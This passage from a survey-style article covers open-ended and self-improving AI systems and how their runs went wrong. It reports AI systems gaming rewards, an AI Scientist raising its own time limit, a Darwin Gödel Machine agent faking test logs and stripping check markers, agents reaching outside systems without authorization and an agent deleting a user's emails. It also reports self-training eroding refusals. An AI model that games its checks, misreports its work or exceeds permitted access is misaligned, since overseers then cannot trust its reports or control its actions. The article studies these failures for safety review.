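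In a two-player game, the difficulty also depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that stores a separate set of high-regret environments for each opponent. The hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average did not necessarily make the hardest pair. As training went on, MAESTRO's laser-tag levels gained more walls and its racing tracks gained more sharp turns. Samvelyan also used regret to find faults in a finished football-playing program, by searching for situations where it did much worse than a reference player.

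### Absolute Zero: problems that a computer can check

A language model can write its problems as programs, which gives it far more freedom than a generator of mazes has. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to act as both proposer and solver. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The system can hide any one of the three parts:

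- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 12.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The list [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], because it also gives 12.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. Python then tests this program on examples that the solver has not seen.

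For deduction and abduction, training works like this:

1. The proposer receives six earlier problems from an archive and an instruction to write a different one.
2. Python runs the proposed program. The problem is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of forbidden modules and gives the same output twice.
3. The solver attempts the problem eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
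4. Python checks the solver's answers, and the training algorithm updates the model for both roles.

The archive started with a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-written problems. The underlying model had already trained on a lot of human text and code, and people had chosen Python and the three types of problem.

The best version with 7 billion parameters raised its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while three models that had practised on human-written mathematics scored between 41.6 and 45.8. The size of its gain in mathematics is still surprising, because it had practised on coding problems it wrote itself.

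Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. Zhao and colleagues set their runs at 500 steps, so their results don't show how long the improvement would last. A version built on a Llama model gained only 3.2 points and sometimes produced alarming reasoning.

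### How hard a problem should be

Ideally, the proposer's reward would be the solver's learning progress on each problem. Because that is expensive to measure, designers use the solver's success rate as a substitute. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward in *Absolute Zero* is:

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that is highest when p is one half:

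r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

With eight attempts per problem, the two formulas give:

| Successes out of 8 | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula in *Absolute Zero* gives a problem that the solver solves once in eight attempts seven times the reward of one it solves seven times. The formula in *R-Zero* rewards those two problems equally and gives four times as much for a problem solved half the time.

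In *Absolute Zero*, chance weakens the proposer's preference for very hard problems. If the solver's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it will fail all eight attempts about 34 per cent of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward. The average reward for a problem with true success rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 0.06. Using more computing power to measure difficulty would therefore push the proposer towards harder problems, even with the same reward formula.

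Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for choosing problems that the solver gets right half the time. They cite a result that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. This quantity is 0.25 at four successes out of eight and about 0.11 at one or seven. Because it is only a lower bound, the solver could still learn more from a problem it usually fails than from one it solves half the time.

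The choice of formula may matter less than it seems. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems but not to propose them, its average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's instructions reduced the score to 43.8. In that experiment, showing the proposer its earlier problems helped more than rewarding it for proposing problems of the right difficulty.

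### R-Zero: agreement in place of a check

*R-Zero* sets ordinary mathematics questions in words, and no program checks the answers, so its p is the share of answers that match the most common one. In the table, "one success" would mean that the solver gave eight different answers, and "eight successes" would mean that it gave the same answer every time, right or wrong.

Suppose the solver tries a question eight times and gives the same wrong answer four times, the right answer once and three other wrong answers. If Python checks the answers, one attempt in eight has succeeded. If the most common answer is taken as correct, p is one half, so the proposer gets the full reward of 1. The solver then practises on this question with the wrong answer marked as correct.

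The method starts with two copies of one model. In each round:

1. The proposer writes questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The proposer's reward is the formula above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of ten answers agree.
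3. The solver trains on these questions, with the most common answer as the correct one.

A system can learn from its own majority vote, at least for a while. *R-Zero* raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points according to the paper's abstract, or by 7.4 according to its main table. Huang and colleagues also ran *Absolute Zero* on the same four base models, and *R-Zero* scored higher in mathematics on all four.

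The gains did not last. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while one with 4 billion improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply in the fourth. The published benchmark scores come from the end of the third round, before the larger model declined.

As the questions became harder, the majority answer became less reliable. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the majority answer was right on 79 per cent of the first set, 69 per cent of the second and 63 per cent of the third. A separate check with Gemini as the judge gave a steeper fall, from 71 to 49 per cent.

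Wrong answers do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49 per cent were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on material it generated also reduces variety and strengthens its existing biases. When they used one model for both roles, it peaked after a single round, and its majority answers were less accurate from the start. *Absolute Zero* also uses one model for both roles but does not collapse in this way, probably because Python supplies the correct answers.

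### What changed in 2026

Several later methods try to stop the majority from teaching mistakes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that a common training algorithm, GRPO, makes the problem worse. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. If a share f of the answers matches the majority and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, each matching answer has the relative score:

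√((1 − f) / f)

This is about 0.4 when seven of eight answers agree, 1 when four agree, and 2.6 when only one answer counts as correct. The weaker the agreement, the more each supposedly correct answer changes the model. The paper's remedy is to reward an answer only when the vote is clear, and otherwise to learn only from answers that are probably wrong.

When a verifier can't confirm the majority answer, rewarding that answer anyway may reinforce a mistake, but giving every answer zero teaches the model nothing. *JURY-RL* (2026) instead penalizes the majority answer and divides credit among the alternatives, with a milder penalty when the majority was small. These repairs have a limit, because agreement alone doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that majority-vote training can improve a model at first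 and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

Other work changes the proposer's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a term for disagreement among several versions of the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that uncertainty measures how confused a solver is, but not whether a problem would teach it to use its tools better. A blurred photograph, for example, might produce an even split of answers without teaching the agent anything, which is another case of the noise trap. Some work, such as *Learning What to Practice* (2026), still uses the older reward.

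The methods have spread beyond mathematics and code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that take several searches to answer, and a solver tries to answer them with a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it to write harder ones. *Agent0* pairs two agents that can use tools. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, so its results depend on whether the judge can recognize a good answer.

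### What a verifier can and cannot check

Code and formal mathematics are convenient because they are easy to check. Python can run a program in a fraction of a second, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof, even if no mathematician can follow it. Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo, a 2024 system in which one agent proposes conjectures in formal mathematics and another tries to prove them.

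A problem can have a correct answer and still be a bad problem. In one example from *Absolute Zero*, the proposer described a task that would require "deep algorithmic reasoning" to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list. The program it wrote uses only the length of the list, so any list of the right length is a correct answer. The problem runs, gives the same output every time and passes all of Python's tests, but it is not the problem the proposer described.

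Most research questions don't allow even this much checking. A biological hypothesis may need months of experiments, and a drug may need years of trials, which is too slow for a loop that tries thousands of problems a day. Huang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue, where no answer is clearly correct.

### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang argue that current systems search within a framework that people have supplied. This framework includes the concepts a system can use to express an answer and the standard for judging that answer. They call the difficulty of inventing useful new concepts the vocabulary gap. As an example, they ask whether a model with no exposure to mathematics, shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, would invent the concept of number and use it again later. They believe that no current system would,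 though they have not run the experiment.

They propose a test for when a new concept is worth having, based on how long it takes to write down solutions. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, and L′(f) the length once it has the new concept. If the system finds no solution, the length is infinite. Defining the concept costs L(π). The concept must shorten the total:

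L(π) + sum of L′(f) over all tasks < sum of L(f) over all tasks

It must also bring some previously unreachable tasks within the budget. Suppose ten tasks each need a solution of 100 symbols. A concept that takes 150 symbols to define and cuts each solution to 60 reduces the total from 1,000 to 750. For a single task, it would raise the total from 100 to 210, so the concept saves symbols only when several tasks use it.

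The two requirements do not work together as written. If a task was unsolvable before, its length was infinite, which made the old total infinite too. Any finite new total is then smaller, even if the concept is clumsy. If another task remains unsolvable, both totals are infinite and even an excellent concept fails. Counting only the tasks that were solvable from the start would probably fix the first condition. Some programs already invent concepts in a limited way. DreamCoder, for instance, turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, but people supply its tasks and tests.

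The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but the result is slow or expensive to obtain, as in a drug trial. Cao and Yang argue that in harder cases no existing standard can measure the concept's value, because the tasks that would show it cannot yet be stated. Entropy, for example, became important through later theories and technologies that depended on it. A reward for learning progress does not solve this problem, since it measures how much better a system explains the experience it has now.

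One reply is that human scientists cannot measure such future value either. Cao and Yang partly accept this, and say that science still advances because many people pursue ideas that look useless at the time. By that argument, an AI system might need a large archive of unproven concepts more than an unusually good way of judging them. Their paper is conceptual and does not test whether such an archive would help.

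### Does AI ask good research questions?

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas from people and a language model. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write ideas and others to review them without knowing their origin. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas.

In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. A reviewer who only reads a proposal can miss why it will not work. Both studies covered a single field and used a model from 2024, so their results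 may not apply to current systems.

An idea can look new on its own and still resemble most of what the same model produces. When Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Cao and Yang cite three 2026 studies, by Bao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Tang and Yang, as finding that language models' ideas are narrow and mostly recombine existing ones. This lack of variety matters for a problem-seeking system because it may run thousands of times without a person to push it in a new direction.

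### Systems that revise their own evaluators

Cao and Yang conclude that a fully open-ended system would have to change its standards as well as its concepts. They define four levels of autonomy. A level 0 system answers within a fixed framework, and a level 1 system also improves its answers through repeated checks by a fixed verifier. At level 2, a system can add some concepts of its own, but people still set the standard of success. A level 3 system would decide which problems are worth pursuing, invent concepts and revise the standards for judging them. In July 2026 they knew of no general AI system that clearly reached level 3, although the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, already changes its evaluator along with its agents.

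They also warn that such a system could drift away from its original objectives, exploit its own stand-in measures or create harmful concepts. It would be hard to constrain because of the same ability that would make it open-ended. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had a version of this problem in the early 1980s. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including those it used to judge what was worth pursuing, and some rules survived by assigning themselves credit for successes.

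Cao and Yang recommend that designers correct a stand-in measure against real outcomes as they become available. They also call for human oversight, outside validation and limits on self-modification from the start. But real outcomes may arrive years late, and in the hardest cases the system would work on questions for which people have no standard yet.

A designer can instead keep the verifier out of the system's reach, as *Absolute Zero* does with Python. By Cao and Yang's account, that would keep the system below level 3. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't require a system to be able to change its verifier. Under that definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for expert players even though the rules for deciding the winner never changed.

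## How open-ended runs have gone wrong and how it showed

In 2016 researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there hitting them instead of finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies a stated measure while defeating its purpose. The failure came from a faulty fixed objective, not from open-endedness.

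A reviewer can judge whether open-endedness caused a failure by asking whether it could also have happened in a system with a fixed goal and fixed problems. The boat's failure could have, and so could several of the best-known failures of open-ended systems.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from across machine learning, including the boat. The scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts of 16 of them. The collection is good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often, because the cases were chosen for being surprising.

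### Novelty that costs nothing

In one case, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. The game rarely gives clear rewards, so he added one for novelty. His program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. At first this worked well, and the agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors.

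The agent then stopped in one part of the first town, which had animated water and flowers and characters walking about. The movement kept producing new screens, so staying there earned more reward than walking to the next town. Whidden found the cause by looking at where the agent was stuck. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

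This is the noise trap again, and it comes from the open-ended part of the design. An agent rewarded only for winning badges would have had no reason to watch flowers. The early sign is that the novelty reward stays high after the agent stops reaching new places. To spot this, a reviewer needs a measure that the reward doesn't use, such as the agent's position on the map.

ACES, a 2024 system by Pourcel and colleagues, generates programming puzzles and tries to cover many combinations of skills, but it filled its archive with puzzles whose apparent differences existed only in their labels. One language model writes a puzzle with its solution, and a program checks that the solution works. A second model then reads the code and labels the puzzle with the skills it requires. Those labels determine the puzzle's cell in the archive.

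In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began to put a long comment at the top of its code, claiming that the puzzle needed skills such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code itself was simple and unrelated to the comment, but the second model copied its list of skills from the comment. Most of the archive's cells filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a wide range of difficult puzzles. They fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code, without the comment.

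This could happen without either model intending it. An archive that keeps any puzzle with a new label will also keep puzzles that get new labels only because of their comments. A reviewer could take puzzles from distant cells, delete the comments and have the puzzles relabelled. If most of them then land in a few cells, the apparent variety came from the comments.

Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, had a similar fault. Some of its prompts caused the classifier that judged the answers to mark safe ones as unsafe, so the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. Reading a sample of the answers would have exposed this.

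### Unequal tests

A system that sets its own problems can also set them unfairly. PAIRED, the regret-based method, rewards its generator when the second agent outscores the first. In a maze, this comparison is fair because both agents face the same walls. Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots, where the generator changed the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot moved.

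According to Dharna and colleagues, the generator applied noticeably stronger forces to the first agent and made the task easier for the second. Suppose the second agent scores 0.9 under light forces and the first scores 0.2 under heavy ones. The estimated regret is 0.7, which gives the generator a large reward. But if both agents would have scored 0.9 under the light forces, the true difference on that task is zero, and the first agent has learned nothing useful from the heavy forces.

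The researchers never fully worked out how the generator told the agents apart. The two may have come to move through different positions, in which case a robot's position would have revealed which agent was controlling it. A reviewer could record the forces used on one agent and replay them on the other. If the gap between the scores disappears, it came from unequal treatment. This failure depends on problem-setting, because a fixed list of problems can't adapt to the agent attempting them.

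### More exploration finds more loopholes

One standard task in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on a reward derived from a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. Their agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at the task, where earlier methods had often failed.

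In the recordings, the agent stayed on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, and while the effect lasts, every monster's appearance changes at random at each step. Often a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted this as success.

This is ordinary specification gaming, because the goal was fixed and the test for reaching it was faulty. Earlier algorithms had not found the loophole, and Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent did because it explored more deeply and came across rarer parts of the game. Better exploration can therefore expose faults that were in an environment all along, so a clean record with weaker agents doesn't guarantee that the environment is sound. The early sign was that the agent succeeded without taking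 the steps that should lead to success. A plot of success against the deepest level reached would have shown this at once.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced the AI Scientist in 2024. It started from existing code on a machine-learning topic, proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results as papers. It produced hundreds of papers in a week. Each experiment was limited to two hours.

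In one run, the system edited its experiment script so that the script started itself again, and each copy launched another until the run crashed. In another run, the experiments hit the time limit. Instead of making the code faster, the system raised the limit from two hours to four. The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the system's level of ability.

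These edits changed a number in code that the system had permission to change, though the press treated them as a machine escaping its limits. Any coding agent under pressure to finish might do the same, whether or not it chose its own research topic. Some programs written by FunSearch, which Google DeepMind aimed at one mathematical problem at a time, went further by finding the correct answer in the computer's memory and changing it to make it easier to match. In both cases, a reviewer can check for changes to files or memory that set limits, launch programs or compute scores, even when the results look good.

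A second version of the AI Scientist, from 2025, no longer needed people to supply the starting code, and it explored experiments as a branching tree. These changes gave the system more freedom in the code it wrote, which left reviewers more code to check. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code by design. It takes its name partly from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts from a single coding agent, made of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats the following steps:

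1. The program picks a parent from the archive of agents. An agent with a high score and few offspring has the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on a few programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
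5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents could view and replace parts of a file, while the original had handled only whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

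Both parts of the design helped, since progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, and a bad change made later progress harder when each new agent could build only on the latest one. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two drops in score, so a search that kept only improvements would have ended that line early.

A reviewer can test such gains by running the agent on tasks that played no part in the selection, or on a different benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7 on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores on a small set of tasks usually overstates how good the chosen agent is. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2, so it had learned more than tricks for one test. The agent that had evolved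 on Polyglot scored 24.5 on SWE-bench, up from the original's 20.0, which is much weaker evidence that the gains carry over.

The failure came in a separate experiment on hallucination, which Sakana AI, a participant in the work, described when it announced the system. Agents sometimes wrote fake output from tools they had never run, such as a log showing that tests had passed. The fake log then became part of the agent's input, so in later steps the agent treated the code as tested. The researchers asked the system to reduce this behaviour and scored the agents with a check that relied on special markers in the record of tool use.

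Some of the changes helped. But in one case an agent removed the markers against its instructions, and the check then passed even though the problem was unsolved. The researchers could find the change because the archive keeps every agent's lineage and each edit to its code. The warning sign is a jump in a safety score together with an edit to the code that records the evidence.

Any optimizer that can edit its own check may end up disabling it, so this failure too is not specific to open-endedness. But the archive could make it worse, because a false high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and its offspring would start with the markers already missing.

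Systems can defeat a check without using language. In a 2001 experiment with self-copying programs, Wilke and colleagues tried to block every mutation that sped up copying by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. The problem showed up as a mismatch between the test results and the copying rates in the main population.

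In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change how the archive worked or how the program chose parents. Some later systems have altered these parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, so a reviewer of such a system also has to check that procedure for edits.

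### One alarming passage

*Absolute Zero* reports one alarming passage of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues labelled an "uh-oh moment". While planning a new programming problem, a model built on Llama 3.1 wrote that the program should be ludicrously convoluted and that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

The setting makes this less sinister. The model was acting as the proposer, and its job was to write hard problems. Talk of outsmarting the reader is a plausible, if unpleasant, way to continue text about a difficult puzzle. The passage doesn't show that the model had such an aim in any other setting, or that it acted on one. A training run also produces a lot of text, so one striking example is weak evidence of how common such statements are.

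Counting similar passages at regular intervals would be more informative, because it would show whether they become more frequent. A reviewer could also test how the model responds to harmful requests, regardless of what it writes about its aims.

### Four routes of decline

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran tests of this second kind on finished *Absolute Zero* models. These were built on Qwen, so the results don't bear directly on the Llama passage. Every model they tested became less safe after training on its own problems. They also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted downwards, even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

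SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through tasks that get harder as it improves, changed in a similar way. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

These comparisons are of the same model before and after training, so they don't show whether self-set problems caused the damage or whether the same amount of training on human-written problems would have caused it too.

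Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for any harmful change that arises as an agent improves itself. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (how it combines several calls to a model). The table gives some of their results.

| Route | What the agent did | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stored strategies from three rounds of software repair | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
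| Workflow | Used a workflow optimized over 20 rounds for coding tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Own tools | Made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | Unsafe outcomes, average of eight models | not measured | 65.5% |
| Outside tools | Adopted public software with hidden malicious code | Refusals, best of six models | not measured | 7.3% |

The memory result is the most striking because the language model itself did not change. Notes on ordinary software repair were enough to halve the refusals, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

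In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then got worse suddenly. It granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was offering refunds it should not have given. A reviewer who checked only the first 50 rounds would have seen nothing wrong. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that a sudden change can happen but not how often.

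Seven leading models also received histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, they took the unsafe option in 71.8 per cent of cases, and none did so without the histories. But Shao and colleagues wrote these histories by hand to contain the misleading pattern, so the figure measures how easily such a pattern sways a model, not how often one would arise in real use.

The optimized workflow made three separate attempts at each request and then chose the best one. The selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, and for a harmful request the more detailed answer was often the more harmful one. Nobody would find this problem by reading a diagram of the workflow, so the refusal tests have to be repeated on the whole agent, with its current memory and workflow, each time it changes.

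The two results for tools have no earlier measurement to compare with. They show that agents make and adopt unsafe tools, which is a serious weakness, but the agents may have had this weakness from the start. The unsafe rate for self-made tools ranged from 56 to 76 per cent across models, and each model faced only 25 cases.

These experiments are better evidence about agents that modify themselves than about open-ended ones. The workflow search optimized for a fixed benchmark, and the coding agent stored notes on problems that people had set. Only the tests of self-training involved systems that generated their own tasks. Shao and colleagues recovered part of the lost safety with added instructions or further training, but never all of it.

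The memory experiments are also the closest controlled evidence for stories about personal assistants that rewrote their own instructions or lost a safety instruction. To assess such a story, a reviewer needs the instructions from before and after, and a log of what happened in between. Without these, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent rewrote the instruction, the software dropped it to save space, or the owner misremembers it.

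### Measuring curiosity beyond the task

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems without authorization during testing. It would be useful to know in advance how strongly a model tends to go beyond its task.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a measure among its 29 tests. It defines curiosity as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorized scope, and counts it as one of five "misaligned motives". The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking a person's approval at the expense of truth or safety).

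The curiosity score is the average of a model's scores on two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first test gives the model 200 ambiguous requests and measures the share to which it responds with a clarifying question. The second gives it 150 multiple-choice questions in which exploring something unknown would reduce safety, and measures the share on which it chooses to explore.

Across 13 leading models, curiosity scores were generally lower than those for bias in favour of AI and sycophancy, on which many models scored about 0.5 or more. In Qwen3.5-27B, the model the researchers later tried to make safer, curiosity was below the 0.3 threshold they had set for treatment. In three Qwen models, extended reasoning raised the average of the five motives by 18 to 33 per cent, but that average doesn't show how much curiosity itself rose.

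The low scores are only mildly reassuring, because the first test counts asking what an ambiguous request means as curiosity. Asking is usually a sign of care, and it leaves the decision with the user. A model that always asks and never accepts a risk in order to explore would score 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. A model that never asks but takes the risky option half the time would score 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25. The first model would be rated twice as curious, although the second is more worrying.

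Both tests also consist of questions and answers, so neither shows what a model would do with real tools. The framework's overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates in simulated long tasks. But that score multiplies motive, capability and the ability to evade monitoring. Curiosity is only one-fifth of the motive score, so the correlation could be just as high if curiosity predicted nothing.

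The measure is also harder to apply to an open-ended system, because exploration beyond the task is defined only if somebody has said where the task ends. A coding agent that reads an unrelated private folder has clearly left its task. For a system told to find its own interesting problems, the same folder might count as a promising place to look, unless the designer has listed it as off limits.

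## What can be predicted before a run

Most of the warning signs in past failures came from logs, recordings and scores, which exist only once a system is running. A reviewer deciding whether to approve an experiment has only the design, reports of similar systems and perhaps a short trial run. In *Position*, an updated version of the paper that puts safety before the deployment of open-ended AI, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that such evidence can never be enough, because open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition.

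### From novelty to failed certificates

The argument starts from the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict. For example, a system might make a series of scientific discoveries. Some may be harmless, but others might help somebody make a dangerous biological agent, and an observer at the start can't tell which kind will come later.

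Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as the harm that an observer expects from it. Write R(t, T) for the expected harm of artifact number T, as an observer estimates it after seeing t artifacts, and ε for the highest acceptable risk. Certification fails if there are artifacts T and T*, with t < T < T*, such that:

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T*) > ε

An earlier artifact can pass a safety test that a later one fails, so approving a system's 20th design is no reason to trust its 200th, and a single test before deployment can't settle whether the system is safe. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what an agent will do. That basis can be weak, since the boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets also had a fixed reward.

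The formula describes a milder problem than the words around it, because the same observer makes both estimates at the same time. Say the limit is 1, and after ten artifacts the reviewer puts the risk at 0.2 for artifact 20 and at 3 for artifact 200. This reviewer already knows that the run will become too dangerous, and can approve only the early part. It would be much worse if the reviewer also estimated 0.2 for artifact 200 and discovered the true figure only when the artifact arrived:

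R(t, T*) ≤ ε but R(T*, T*) > ε

Neither failure follows from the novelty condition, which has no term for harm. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula about human values can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The formulas describe ways a certificate can fail, but whether a particular system's certificate will fail depends on what that system can do.

### Where the argument goes too far

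One step in the mathematics is wrong. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a higher probability, which is true of the common log loss, −ln p. They infer that an artifact with a higher expected loss must have a lower expected probability. But the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. Compare an artifact A, to which the observer always gives a probability of 0.3, with an artifact B, to which the observer gives 0.9 or 0.01 with equal chance, depending on how B turns out:

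| Artifact | Probability given | Mean probability | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.01 | 0.455 | 2.36 |

B has both the higher expected loss and the higher mean probability. With log loss, however, a higher expected loss does imply a lower geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.3 for A and about 0.095 for B. Later artifacts are still harder to predict in that sense. An observer of B is nearly right half the time and badly surprised the other half. An average can hide this, so a reviewer should ask how bad the worst surprises were in earlier runs.

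The harm an artifact can cause may be bounded in advance even when the artifact itself can't be predicted. AlphaGo's moves could surprise experts, but the worst possible result was a lost game. If no artifact can cause more harm than some ceiling H, then R(t, T) ≤ H for every artifact, however novel. If H is also below ε, every artifact is known to pass before the run.

The ceiling has to cover everything an artifact can affect, including the people who read it. A program in a sandbox can't synthesize a molecule it designs, but someone who reads the design might. Small harms also add up. If each artifact can waste at most £1 of computing, a million artifacts can waste up to £1 million.

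Sheth and colleagues cite a reported case in which an agent running on the OpenClaw software began to delete its user's emails after the software had shortened the agent's working record and dropped an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. It would have been hard to predict when this would happen, but anyone could have known beforehand that an agent with permission to delete emails might delete them all.

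Unlike the observer in the novelty condition, a reviewer can keep learning. In the toy example from the first section, the loss equals the number of artifacts since the observer's last update. A reviewer who can tolerate a loss of 5 must update at least once every five artifacts, or 20 times a day if the system produces 100 artifacts a day.

Learnability doesn't guarantee that such a schedule exists. If the toy formula is changed to L(t, T) = 2T − t, the loss still rises with T and falls with t, so the system still meets both conditions. But an observer who updates after every artifact now has a loss of T + 1 on the next one, artifact T, which is 11 for artifact 10 and 101 for artifact 100. With a tolerance of 5, the loss is too high from the fifth artifact on. A reviewer therefore needs to measure how badly an up-to-date observer predicts the next artifact and whether that error grows, because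 the definition doesn't supply this. A trial run can provide the measurement, at least for the length of the trial.

### An agent that has to try everything

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

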